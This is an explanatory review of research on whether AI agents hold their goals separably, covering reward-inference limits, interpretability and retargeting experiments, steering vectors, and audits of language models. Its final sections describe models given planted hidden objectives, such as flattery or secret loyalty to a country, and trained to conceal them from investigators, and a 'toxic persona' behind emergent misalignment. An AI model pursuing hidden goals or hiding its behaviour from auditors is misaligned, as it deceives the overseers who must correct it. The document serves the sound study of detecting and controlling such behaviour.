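Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that knowing exactly what an agent would do in every possible situation is not enough to determine its goal. They had human preferences in mind, but the mathematics applies to any policy. They describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where the reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation and the planner p turns a reward function into a policy. In Carlsmith's terms, R would be the content of the goal slot and p would belong to the engine. An observer sees only the policy π = p(R) and has to work out both p and R from it.

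A maze agent that always turns left at a junction, towards a red cross, might value a left turn at 1 and a right turn at 0 and choose the higher number. It would also turn left if it valued a left turn at −1 and a right turn at 0 and chose the lower number.

The general proof takes one line. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p that treats every reward function as if its signs were reversed, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

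(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

A rational agent that wants red crosses and an anti-rational one that wants to avoid them therefore behave identically everywhere, so watching them in more mazes cannot help. Other pairs also produce the same policy:

- an indifferent planner that follows π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else.

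In fact every reward function is compatible with every policy, because one can always pair it with a planner that ignores it.

Most people would respond that these explanations are contrived and that one should choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work. They measure the complexity of an object, K, as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it:

1. Applying a planner to a reward function takes only a few lines of code. A program that produces any compatible pair can therefore also produce π with a small addition, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π.
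2. A few lines of code are also enough to turn π into the indifferent or the greedy pair. These pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than π.
3. It follows that no compatible pair, including the correct one, can be much simpler than the contrived pairs.
4. Reversing the signs of both p and R takes very little code, so (−p, −R) is about as simple as (p, R).

For example, suppose the shortest program for π is 10,000 bits long and each of these additions takes at most 100 bits. The contrived pairs then need at most 10,100 bits, and every compatible pair needs at least 9,900. The correct pair can therefore be at most 200 bits simpler than a contrived one, however much behaviour the observer has seen.

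### Premises and replies

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct pair takes one symbol and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum take little code. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but a language in which these operations took little code only for the preferred answer would already have that answer built in.

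Counting a program's running time as well doesn't help. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for every available action, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a slightly longer planner can detect that the reward function contains the policy and run the policy only once. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one can divide the complexity between them in any proportion.

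They also conjecture that the correct pair for a human is considerably more complex than the contrived ones, because human irrationality is full of detail that an accurate planner would have to include. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for some goods than for others. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. This argument is weaker for a maze agent that searches for a stored target, because a search algorithm and the words "red cross" may be the shortest way to produce its whole policy. The correct pair would then be among the simplest, along with the contrived ones.

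People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and how rational others are. Assuming that β is positive when calculating MEG is a normative assumption, since it rules out the anti-rational mouse. For trained agents, such assumptions may have other grounds, like the rewards used in training, but these are not facts about the finished agent's behaviour.

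A more practical reply is that all compatible pairs give the same policy, so someone who only wants to predict what the agent will do doesn't have to choose between them. But the pairs differ in what would happen if someone changed one component. Suppose an engineer believes that an agent is rational, and changes its reward function so that blue rings are worth 1 and everything else 0. If the agent is in fact anti-rational, it will now avoid blue rings. Choosing between pairs therefore means working out how the agent would respond to editing, which is what encapsulation concerns. An intervention could settle this, provided the agent has separate components to change.

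Armstrong and Mindermann also describe how looking inside an agent could help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to stay in the hand. If she wants his money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if it is above one half. If she is in love with him and wants him to win, she estimates her chance from his behaviour and stays in if it is below one half. Her decision is the same in both cases, but anyone who could read her decision procedure would know what she wants. This works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and researchers who study a neural network have to find and label its quantities themselves.

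### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the whole policy, but real observers see an agent in some situations and want to predict what it will do in others. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Alexis Bellot and colleagues study how far such prediction is possible. They assume that an agent acts on a world model that agrees with its observed interactions, and work out the range of behaviour that this assumption allows in a new environment. In one proof, they construct a model that matches everything observed but fills in the unobserved cases with the most extreme outcomes possible.

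A simple example with made-up numbers shows how this works. A dispatcher sends a delivery robot by road on dry days, which are 60% of all days, and by footpath on wet days. The robot delivers on time on 90% of the dry days and 50% of the wet ones. Now it has to choose a route itself, without knowing the weather. It has only ever wanted to deliver on time. But its record doesn't show what it believes about the road in wet weather or the footpath in dry weather:

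- If it believes that the road always fails in the wet and the footpath always works in the dry, it expects success rates of 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% by road and 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 80% by footpath, so it takes the footpath.
- If it believes the opposite, it expects 54% + 40% = 94% by road and 20% by footpath, so it takes the road.

Here the observer knows the robot's goal and assumes it is perfectly rational, but still cannot predict its choice. If she didn't know the goal, she might wrongly conclude from the choice that the robot prefers one route for its own sake. Such extreme beliefs may be unlikely, and evidence about what the robot believes would narrow the possibilities. Even when behaviour cannot guarantee a conclusion about the robot's goal, the observer may still be able to judge which goal is most probable.

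An observer can learn more by setting the agent's goals. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 that if an agent reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model of its environment. To extract this information, a researcher offers the agent a choice between two goals. For example, she might ask it to try a stiff door ten times and open it either at most six times or at least seven. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. By varying the threshold and noting where the agent switches, she can estimate how likely the door is to open on each attempt. The estimate improves with longer goals and more competent agents, but the theorem doesn't cover agents that plan only one step ahead.

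This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Richens and colleagues take the agent's goals and competence as given and infer only its world model. They also start with an agent that can use the same knowledge to pursue many different goals on request. An observer can change that agent's goal without retraining it, but can't do this with an agent that always seeks red crosses.

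## How is the separateness of a goal measured inside a small trained agent?

Researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone how an agent stores its goal, so some look inside the network. They can read every weight, which is fixed after training, and every activation, which is a number the network computes anew for each observation. They can also change either and watch what the agent does.

Experiments of this kind can test four things:

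- Location: is the goal in an identifiable part of the network?
- Selectivity: if someone edits that part, does the agent keep its competence?
- Retargetability: will the part accept new goals, including goals the agent never had in training?
- Insulation: does the agent's other processing leave the part alone, so that its content stays the same when the agent learns a skill or enters a new situation?

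This grouping is not standard in the literature, and none of the studies below ran all four tests. It is useful because an agent can pass one test and fail another. The planner from the maze example passes the location and selectivity tests. But it would be only partly retargetable if it could hold only descriptions of objects from its training, and it would be poorly insulated if learning about a new kind of wall also changed the stored description.

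### The hope of retargeting the search

The practical hope behind much of this work is that engineers could correct an agent by redirecting its internal search, as Wentworth proposes. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he expects that engineers would have to write the target using the network's own concepts, not just pick a single existing concept. They would probably also have to repeat the edit during training, starting while the search is only partly formed, to keep a misaligned agent from emerging first.

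The comments on the post clarify what experimenters would have to find. One commenter contrasts two designs. In the first, the whole agent is a single search with a fixed goal, and training would probably fill it with shortcuts that suit only that goal. In the second, the agent repeatedly uses a general search routine for different subgoals. Wentworth has the second design in mind and argues that people have something like it, since they can work out how to do almost any task an employer gives them.

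In such an agent, the engineer has to redirect the outermost search, which sets the subgoals for all the others. If she changes only a subgoal, the agent will complete that subgoal and then return to its original goal. An experiment that redirects an agent for a few steps may have changed only a subgoal.

The comments also point out that heuristics are another obstacle. Suppose heuristics generate ten plans and the agent searches only among those. If all ten serve the old goal, redirecting the agent's choice achieves little.

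### Counting connections

The simplest way to look for separate parts is to treat the network as a graph, with its units as points and its weights as connections, and to ask whether the units form clusters. The usual measure is modularity, Q:

Q = (1/2m) × Σ [A_vw − (k_v × k_w)/2m] × δ(c_v, c_w)

- The sum Σ runs over all pairs of units v and w, counting each pair in both directions.
- A_vw is the strength of the connection between v and w.
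- k_v is the total strength of all of v's connections.
- m is the total strength of all connections in the network.
- δ(c_v, c_w) is 1 if v and w are in the same group and 0 otherwise.

The term (k_v × k_w)/2m is the expected connection strength between v and w if the same units had random partners. Q is therefore the share of connections that fall within groups, minus the share that would do so by chance.

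For example, take six units that form two triangles, with one further connection joining the triangles. Six of the seven connections (86%) lie within a triangle. If the units' partners were chosen at random, half of the connections would, on average. If each triangle is a group, Q is 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36. If all six units are in one group, Q is 0. Researchers search for the grouping with the highest Q and compare that Q with the values for randomly wired networks.

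Q is a weak proxy for separate functions, and so for separate goals. A neural network must first be turned into a graph, and there are several ways to do this. For instance, a convolutional filter contains many weights that apply all over the image, and a researcher could summarise it by the overall size of its weights or by how often two channels are active together. These choices can give different clusters, and no choice is clearly right.

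Connection strength also doesn't show how much one part influences another. Two strong connections may cancel each other out on every input. And multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten while dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes Q, even though the network still computes exactly the same function.

Measuring shared information instead of connections has a different problem, because two parts that never communicate will still share a lot of information if both retain most of the image.

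Even a reliable cluster might process the left half of the image or detect walls rather than contain a goal. Researchers have to remove, read or change the cluster to find out what it does.

### Masks and lesions

Csordás and colleagues use weight masks to find the weights that a given function needs. They freeze a trained network and give each weight a switch that either keeps it or sets it to zero. They then train only the switches on one part of the original task, with a penalty for each weight kept. The remaining weights are enough to perform that part of the task.

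If an agent seeks crosses in some mazes and rings in others, a researcher could train one mask for each behaviour. If the masks shared the weights for avoiding walls but differed in a small set of others, that small set might be where the goal is located. If they shared almost nothing, the agent would have two largely separate policies. However, a large network contains a huge number of possible subnetworks, so training a mask might find one that produces the behaviour but that the agent never used.

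In a lesion test, the researcher disables one part of the agent and records what the agent can no longer do. Filan and colleagues use lesions to check whether groups of closely connected units are also functional parts.

The success rate alone doesn't show whether a lesion is selective. If a lesion reduces the agent's success rate from 95% of mazes to 30%, the agent may have lost its preference for red crosses or its ability to navigate, and we can tell which only by looking at the paths it takes. If a lesion removes the preference but not navigation, the evidence that the two are separate is stronger when a lesion somewhere else does the reverse.

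### Probes and their baselines

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations. A linear probe, the most common kind, multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results. If a probe can predict which object an agent will reach in 20 steps, the activations contain information about where the agent is heading.

A probe that predicts the agent's destination from the network's activations may be using information that was already in the image. In a maze with only one object, for example, it could predict the destination just by detecting that object. Researchers therefore train a second probe of the same kind on the raw observation, and count only the first probe's gain in accuracy over the second as evidence of what the network has computed.

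A good probe still doesn't show that the agent uses the information. To test whether it does, researchers edit the activations and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

### An agent that seeks cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made such edits in one of the maze agents trained by Langosco and colleagues, and reported them in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network has 3.5 million weights and 15 convolutional layers. During its training, the cheese was always somewhere in a 5×5 area at the top right corner.

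The researchers first ran the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. Using three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the routes separate, they predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese still mattered after they accounted for walking distance, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent's pursuit of it.

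To find where the network represents the goal, the researchers looked at a layer about halfway through it. The layer has 128 channels, and each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of the channels, the high values were where the cheese was.

They then replaced the activations of these 11 channels in one maze with those from another. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the swap changed the agent's most likely move in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the swap should have had no effect, but it still changed the move in 11%. The channels therefore mostly reflect where the cheese is, but other features of the maze also affect them. The 11% is a rough measure of how far they are from perfect insulation.

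In the best-known edit, Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value. The agent often went to the place in the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right corner.

They scored each edit by the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of making each move on the direct route to the chosen square. If a route has four moves and the agent makes each with probability 0.7, the score is 0.7, although the agent completes the route without a detour only 0.7⁴ = 24% of the time. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they had not found. They describe its goal representations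 as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable".

However, the edits may have changed the agent's beliefs rather than its goal. The 11 channels record where the cheese is, and an agent whose only goal was to reach cheese would also go to the edited square if its internal map showed cheese there. Similarly, when Mini and colleagues subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, the agent sought cheese much less and often behaved as if it could not see any. A stricter test of retargetability would make the agent seek a different object while leaving its map correct.

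The agent's goals were also hard to name. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers describe a mistake they noticed late. They had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and treated other behaviour as exceptions. In some mazes the agent goes to neither place, and they now think its goals are not a combination of those two.

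### An agent with several targets

The maze agent had only one kind of object to seek. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* summarizes a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town. It describes an agent that has to collect blue, green and red keys in that order, opening a lock with each, and then reach a gem. The agent's network has five convolutional layers.

The agent had no separate channels for the different targets. When the researcher put each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor, the same channels responded to all of them, but at different average levels. The researcher then built a maze with four arms, one object in each and no locks. The agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key 52% of the time.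 It could still navigate, though with the largest changes it more often collected nothing.

According to the study, strongly negative activations mark the places the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as the agent collects each object. Raising all the activations therefore makes them resemble those from a later stage of the game, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. Again, the edit might change a belief, this time about how much the agent has already done. The study does not firmly explain why lowering the activations leads the agent to the red key.

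In another experiment, the researcher set the activations to zero in three of the four arms, and the agent always went to the fourth. When the objects changed places, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever was in them, so this edit controls where the agent goes rather than which kind of object it seeks.

This agent is easy to redirect, even though no part of the network is dedicated to its targets. The targets are also poorly insulated, because the activations that distinguish them change with progress through the game. According to the study, many of the edits push activations far outside their normal range, and it is hard to predict which value will send the agent to which object. Edits that set activations to zero are better evidence, because zero is within the normal range.

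### Plans in Sokoban agents

Researchers found targets but no clear planning in the agents above, and the reverse in agents trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull the boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents learned from reward alone, with no built-in planner or model of the game. Their networks process each observation several times before outputting a move.

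In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict which way the agent would next push a box off each square of the board, if at all. Similar probes predicted how the agent itself would next step onto each square. Both sets were far more accurate than probes on the raw observation. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate while the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move.

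They then edited the plans in 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and in 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. To make it take the long one, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, for edits to each of its three layers. As a control, they made edits of similar size with random probes.

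| Edited route | Trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own walk | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The edits changed the route but not the goal, since success meant getting all the boxes onto targets. They are evidence that a plan has an identifiable location in the network, and that one can edit the plan while the agent remains competent.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning process in another Sokoban agent with the same kind of network. They didn't need probes, because single channels show the plan directly. For instance, a high value at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. They classified 59 of the network's 96 channels as path channels. To test this, they erased the state these channels carried over from the previous step, and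 the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't explain this gap, since erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the success rate by 41.3%.

The network builds a plan in four stages, which overlap in time:

1. Filters that detect boxes and targets start short pieces of path next to them.
2. Other filters extend each piece by a square or so at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
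3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same filters pass these back along the path and erase it, which lets an alternative emerge.
4. Where two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

This account led to successful new predictions. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level when Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the extension filters by a factor of 1.4. They also found the main mechanisms in four more networks with different random seeds.

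They argue that the agent is a mesa-optimiser in the sense of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and that its internal values differ slightly from its reward. In training, each step reduced the reward by 0.1, but the path channels don't record path length. The agent prefers short paths only because they usually connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

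There is strong evidence that the agent plans internally, but weaker evidence that it explicitly represents an objective. The agent seems to push boxes to targets because of the filters that start paths at target squares, and these filters are also part of how it plans. Neither team redirected the agent to a different kind of square. An agent can therefore contain something close to the search that Wentworth hopes to find, yet it may be unclear whether anyone could give that search a new goal.

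### The Craftax study

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) tested Wentworth's idea directly in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. The player has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and make tools, and earns rewards for a long list of achievements. Many of these depend on others. For example, making a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood. The author hoped that having many linked goals would encourage the agent to develop a general ability to reason about goals, and that this ability could then be redirected.

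The agent was a transformer with about five million weights that could take past observations into account. It trained for a billion steps.

The author first looked for a goal in the activations by training linear probes to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were very accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what to do next. Adding the probes' directions to the activations, as Bush and colleagues had done in Sokoban, did not make the agent pursue other goals.

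The study concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals, which goes a little further than the test allows. When the observation already predicts the next goal well, a probe on the activations can't do much better, even if the agent stores a goal. The agent might also store goals in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or use categories other than these four. The failed edits make a stored goal less likely, but they used the same probes.

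The second approach looked for goals in the weights:

1. The author fine-tuned a copy of the agent for 50 million steps with a new reward for a single activity. There were 12 such activities, including killing cows, making torches, gathering coal, and placing stone on water. A strong penalty kept changes to the weights small.
2. The author ranked the weights by how much they had changed, and copied only the most changed ones into the original agent. This is called grafting.
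3. The author measured how much of the new reward the original agent now earned, on average over 1,000 episodes.

Grafting between 500 and 50,000 weights (0.01% to 1% of the total) was enough for the original agent to do as well as the fine-tuned one.

Repeating the fine-tuning for one activity with five different random seeds tended to change the same weights. If the changes had been random, almost no weights would have been common to all five runs. The weights for hunting zombies and hunting skeletons also overlapped considerably, as one might expect, since both require exploration and combat. Grafting the weights for two activities at once, and averaging any they shared, produced an agent that mostly pursued both.

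The study interprets the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes" that can be partly redirected, rather than a goal slot or a reusable ability to plan towards whatever goal it receives. Fine-tuning for coal might only strengthen habits that already led the agent to gather coal. Each set of weights belongs to a particular activity, and the study does not show how to insert a goal that the agent has never learned. The study also considers the possibility that the weights evaluate how good each action is for a given goal, and describes the results as inconclusive on whether the agent has editable goal information.

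Grafting a new goal requires first training an agent on that goal, so grafting shows where retraining changed the network but doesn't replace the retraining. A small graft also doesn't prove that a goal is separate from skills. If a small share of a network's weights were enough to implement an entire policy, changing only those weights could switch between any two policies, even if each policy's goals and skills were tangled together. This is probably not the whole explanation in Craftax, because placing stone on water also requires the agent to survive, find stone and mine it, and a few hundred or thousand new weights are unlikely to contain all those skills.

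The results on selectivity are incomplete. The reward for a new activity shows that the agent kept the skills that activity needs, but not whether it could still do everything else or still wanted to. Two grafts mostly worked together, so the goals seem fairly well insulated from each other, but the study did not test whether they are insulated from what the agent knows.

### Several explanations for one network

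Looking inside an agent avoids some of the limits of behavioural evidence but has a similar problem. A circuit is a part of a network that a researcher identifies as responsible for something, and Méloux and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that several circuits can explain the same behaviour.

Correctly run tests can lead to conflicting conclusions about which channels in an agent matter for its goal when those channels are redundant. Suppose a maze agent has two groups of channels, A and B, and either is enough to guide it to the cheese. One researcher disables everything except A, sees that the agent still finds the cheese, and concludes that A is the goal circuit. Another does the same with B and concludes that B is. A third disables A alone, then B alone, sees no effect either time, and concludes that neither matters. This problem could arise in practice, since Mini and colleagues' agent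 has redundant ways of tracking cheese.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) raise a more general difficulty. To claim that a network runs a certain algorithm, a researcher needs a mapping from the algorithm's variables to the network's activations. She can test the mapping by changing a variable, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's does. But if the mapping can be as complicated as she likes, she can find one that passes this test for almost any algorithm.

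The reflex agent from the maze example, which has no stored target, shows how this can happen. Suppose its activations differ in every maze, and a researcher claims it has a variable called "target", currently set to "red cross". To set the target to "blue ring", her mapping first identifies the maze from the activations. It then replaces them with the activations the agent would have if the red cross were where the blue ring is. The agent will then walk to the blue ring in every maze. The test appears to find a goal slot in the agent, although only the mapping treats the target as a separate variable.

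One remedy is to limit the mapping in advance, for example to linear probes or single channels. Taufeeque and colleagues' path channels are convincing partly because anyone can read the plan from them without a complicated decoder. But a researcher who limits the mapping will miss any goal that the network stores in a form the mapping can't read. In the agent with three keys, someone who looked only for a separate channel for each target would have found none.

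A second safeguard is to apply the same method where it should fail, such as to a network with random weights. If the mapping finds a goal slot there too, its result for the trained network is not evidence of one. Bush and colleagues' random probes served a similar purpose. They redirected the agent's walk in about 30% of levels, so a 30% success rate with trained probes would have meant very little.

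Researchers can also fix the mapping and then predict the results of new edits, in mazes and for goals they did not use to construct it. An explanation merely fitted to old results will often fail this test. An engineer needs to choose between two explanations only if they predict different results for an edit she might want to make, and she can then make that edit to see which is right. For the cheese channels, researchers might train an agent to seek both cheese and gems, then copy the activity for "cheese here" onto a square that contains a gem. If the agent goes there even when it is currently seeking gems and another gem is nearer, the channels affect what it pursues, and not only where it believes the cheese is.

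## Do language model agents hold their goals separately?

A language model agent can get its goals from its prompt and from its training. A user can give it a task in the prompt, which is the text it receives as input. Training also leaves it with dispositions that it brings to every task, such as refusing dangerous requests or flattering the user.

Language model agents are designed so that their task can be changed by changing the prompt. A user can ask the same model, with the same weights, for the shortest route through a maze or for the longest. A trained disposition is not written in the prompt, so an engineer who wants to change it has to alter the model's weights or activations. Whether this can be done without affecting the model's knowledge and skills is an open question. A trained disposition can also conflict with the prompted task, in which case the prompt does not fully determine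 what the agent pursues.

### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, pursues a prompted goal. They gave the model a square grid written as text, with symbols for walls, open cells, the goal and the agent's position. They prompted it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. At each step, the model saw the whole grid, wrote out some reasoning and chose a direction.

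The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 cells and from fully open to maze-like. The share of moves on a shortest route fell from 97% on the smallest grids to 79% on the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 67% in the densest mazes.

The researchers then mirrored, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes leave the difficulty the same, and none had a statistically significant effect on performance. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the agent responds to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout. The test may be weak, because if the original goals were already in random places, an agent that did better with goals near the top would improve on some rotated grids and do worse on about as many others, leaving no overall difference. The high accuracy on small grids is better evidence that the agent was heading for the goal.

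Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the route, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the agent no longer needed the key but still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A third kind of grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent indifferent to keys would take that route about half the time, unless it had another reason to prefer it. The tested agent reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% in the same grids without a key.

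Arghal and colleagues suggest that the prompted goal was competing with associations from training, since keys usually mean progress in games. The prompt could also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. In either case, the goal of reaching the target square was not fully separate from the agent's other associations.

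### Maps and plans inside the model

The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A small neural network probe identified up to 76% of cells correctly on 11×11 grids, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The reconstructed maps were coarse. They placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

These maps offer another way to interpret the agent's mistakes. If the agent moves right when the goal is above it, it may be pursuing the goal badly, or it may believe the goal is on the right. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the decoded map, so Arghal and colleagues attribute many failures to inaccurate beliefs rather than weak goal-directedness. Some of these moves probably matched the decoded map by chance, because in a fairly open grid two of the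 four directions often lead towards the goal. Overall, the agent's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded one.

Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model wrote its reasoning, and 66.5% of the time using activations from afterwards. The earlier activations were better for predicting the first five moves together, getting all five right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time, but that is a weak baseline because routes often continue in a straight line. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the wider layout towards the next move.

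To test whether the model uses this information, they copied in activations from a run where the goal or the agent was somewhere else and a different move was correct. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once always changed it, but this is close to giving the model the other grid as input, so it doesn't show where the model stores the information.

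None of these tests checks for a goal slot. The map represents the agent's belief about where the goal square is, and the instruction to go there was the same throughout. To test for a goal slot, researchers could keep the grid fixed and vary the instruction, for example by telling the agent to reach the goal square in some runs and the key in others. They could then copy activations between the two kinds of run and check whether the agent changed its destination while its map stayed the same.

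### Steering character traits

For trained dispositions, the most direct evidence comes from steering, in which researchers add a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to a model's activations. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used this method to control traits such as malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, and called the results persona vectors. They computed each vector in three steps:

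1. They wrote five pairs of instructions. One instruction in each pair encouraged the trait and the other suppressed it.
2. They had the model answer the same 20 questions under each instruction.
3. They averaged the activations in one layer over each set of answers, then subtracted the average without the trait from the average with it.

To steer the model, they multiplied the vector by a number α and added the result to that layer's activations while the model wrote new answers. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

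Strong steering can make a model's answers incoherent, so a fair measure of its effect has to hold coherence constant. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) does this for three small models. With coherence fixed at 80 out of 100, vectors computed by simple subtraction produced average trait scores of 46 for Llama-3.2-3B, 50 for Llama-3.1-8B and 75 for Qwen2.5-7B. When the answers had to be as coherent as those the models gave when prompted for the trait, the scores fell to 29, 30 and 35. Other steering methods scored much higher, at 92, 99 and 87 with coherence at 80. The loss of coherence therefore depends partly on the steering method, not only on how the model stores the trait.

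The damage also depends on which competence one measures. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards six traits. As they increased the steering strength, α, the text quickly became incoherent, but scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.5% for every trait except making things up. Judged by MMLU alone, the edit would have seemed selective, even though the model could no longer write a sensible answer. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the coherence of steered OLMo-3-7B also varied with the source of the vectors, averaging 56 with vectors computed from descriptions of characters and 71 with vectors from dialogue.

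Izawa and colleagues suspected that the damage came from where the vector was added. Researchers usually add it to the residual stream, which is the running total of all the layers' outputs so far and contains information about many things besides the trait. In each model, Izawa and colleagues found the three attention heads that contributed most to the persona vectors. Attention heads are small components that pass information between positions in the text. Steering only these three heads still produced the traits and reduced coherence much less.

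This is good evidence that researchers can find and adjust a trait without severely damaging the rest of the model, but a trait is not necessarily a goal. Izawa and colleagues call the components "Style Modulation Heads" because they mainly affect style and have little effect on factual content. A model that answers questions like a villain might still do its assigned work honestly. Only tests in which the model can act would show whether steering had changed a goal.

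Steering is also less dependable than overwriting a planner's target. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which the same vector strongly affected some answers, had no effect on others and pushed some in the opposite direction. Vectors also often stopped working when researchers reworded the prompt. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports destructive interference between certain persona vectors when researchers combined them, and concludes that traits do not behave like independent sliders.

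Researchers have found similar directions for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's activations down into many separate features. One feature, which they named "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly. Strengthening it made the model behave worse, and weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour. It was also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so fine-tuning seems to have drawn on something the model had already learned.

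Removing a shared direction might correct a model's bad behaviour on many topics at once, but it might not remove the narrower habit that fine-tuning taught. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Anna Soligo and others that found distinct directions for broad and narrow misalignment. An engineer who removed the broad direction would therefore still have to test the model on the kind of task it was fine-tuned on.

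### Planted behaviours

Researchers can also study hidden goals by planting one and seeing whether investigators can find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others ran such an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues used several of its techniques in a larger successor, *AuditBench* (2026), for which they built 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country.

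Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models trained on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. Others trained on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which a model called PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, and were then told in a prompt that they were PRISM-4. Both methods worked, so a model can acquire a behaviour just by learning that the behaviour is its own. Many models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it, again in two ways.

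The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most useful additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model wrote a variety of unfinished texts, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format.

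Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less, and how much they helped depended on how the behaviour had been planted. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models trained on documents and given the weaker training in concealment, but made almost no difference for models trained on conversations.

These results may therefore not apply to goals that nobody planted. A method that finds a behaviour learned from documents may miss the same behaviour learned from examples, and an unplanned goal could arise in another way. Some planted behaviours, such as flattery, may also be habits that don't involve a goal.

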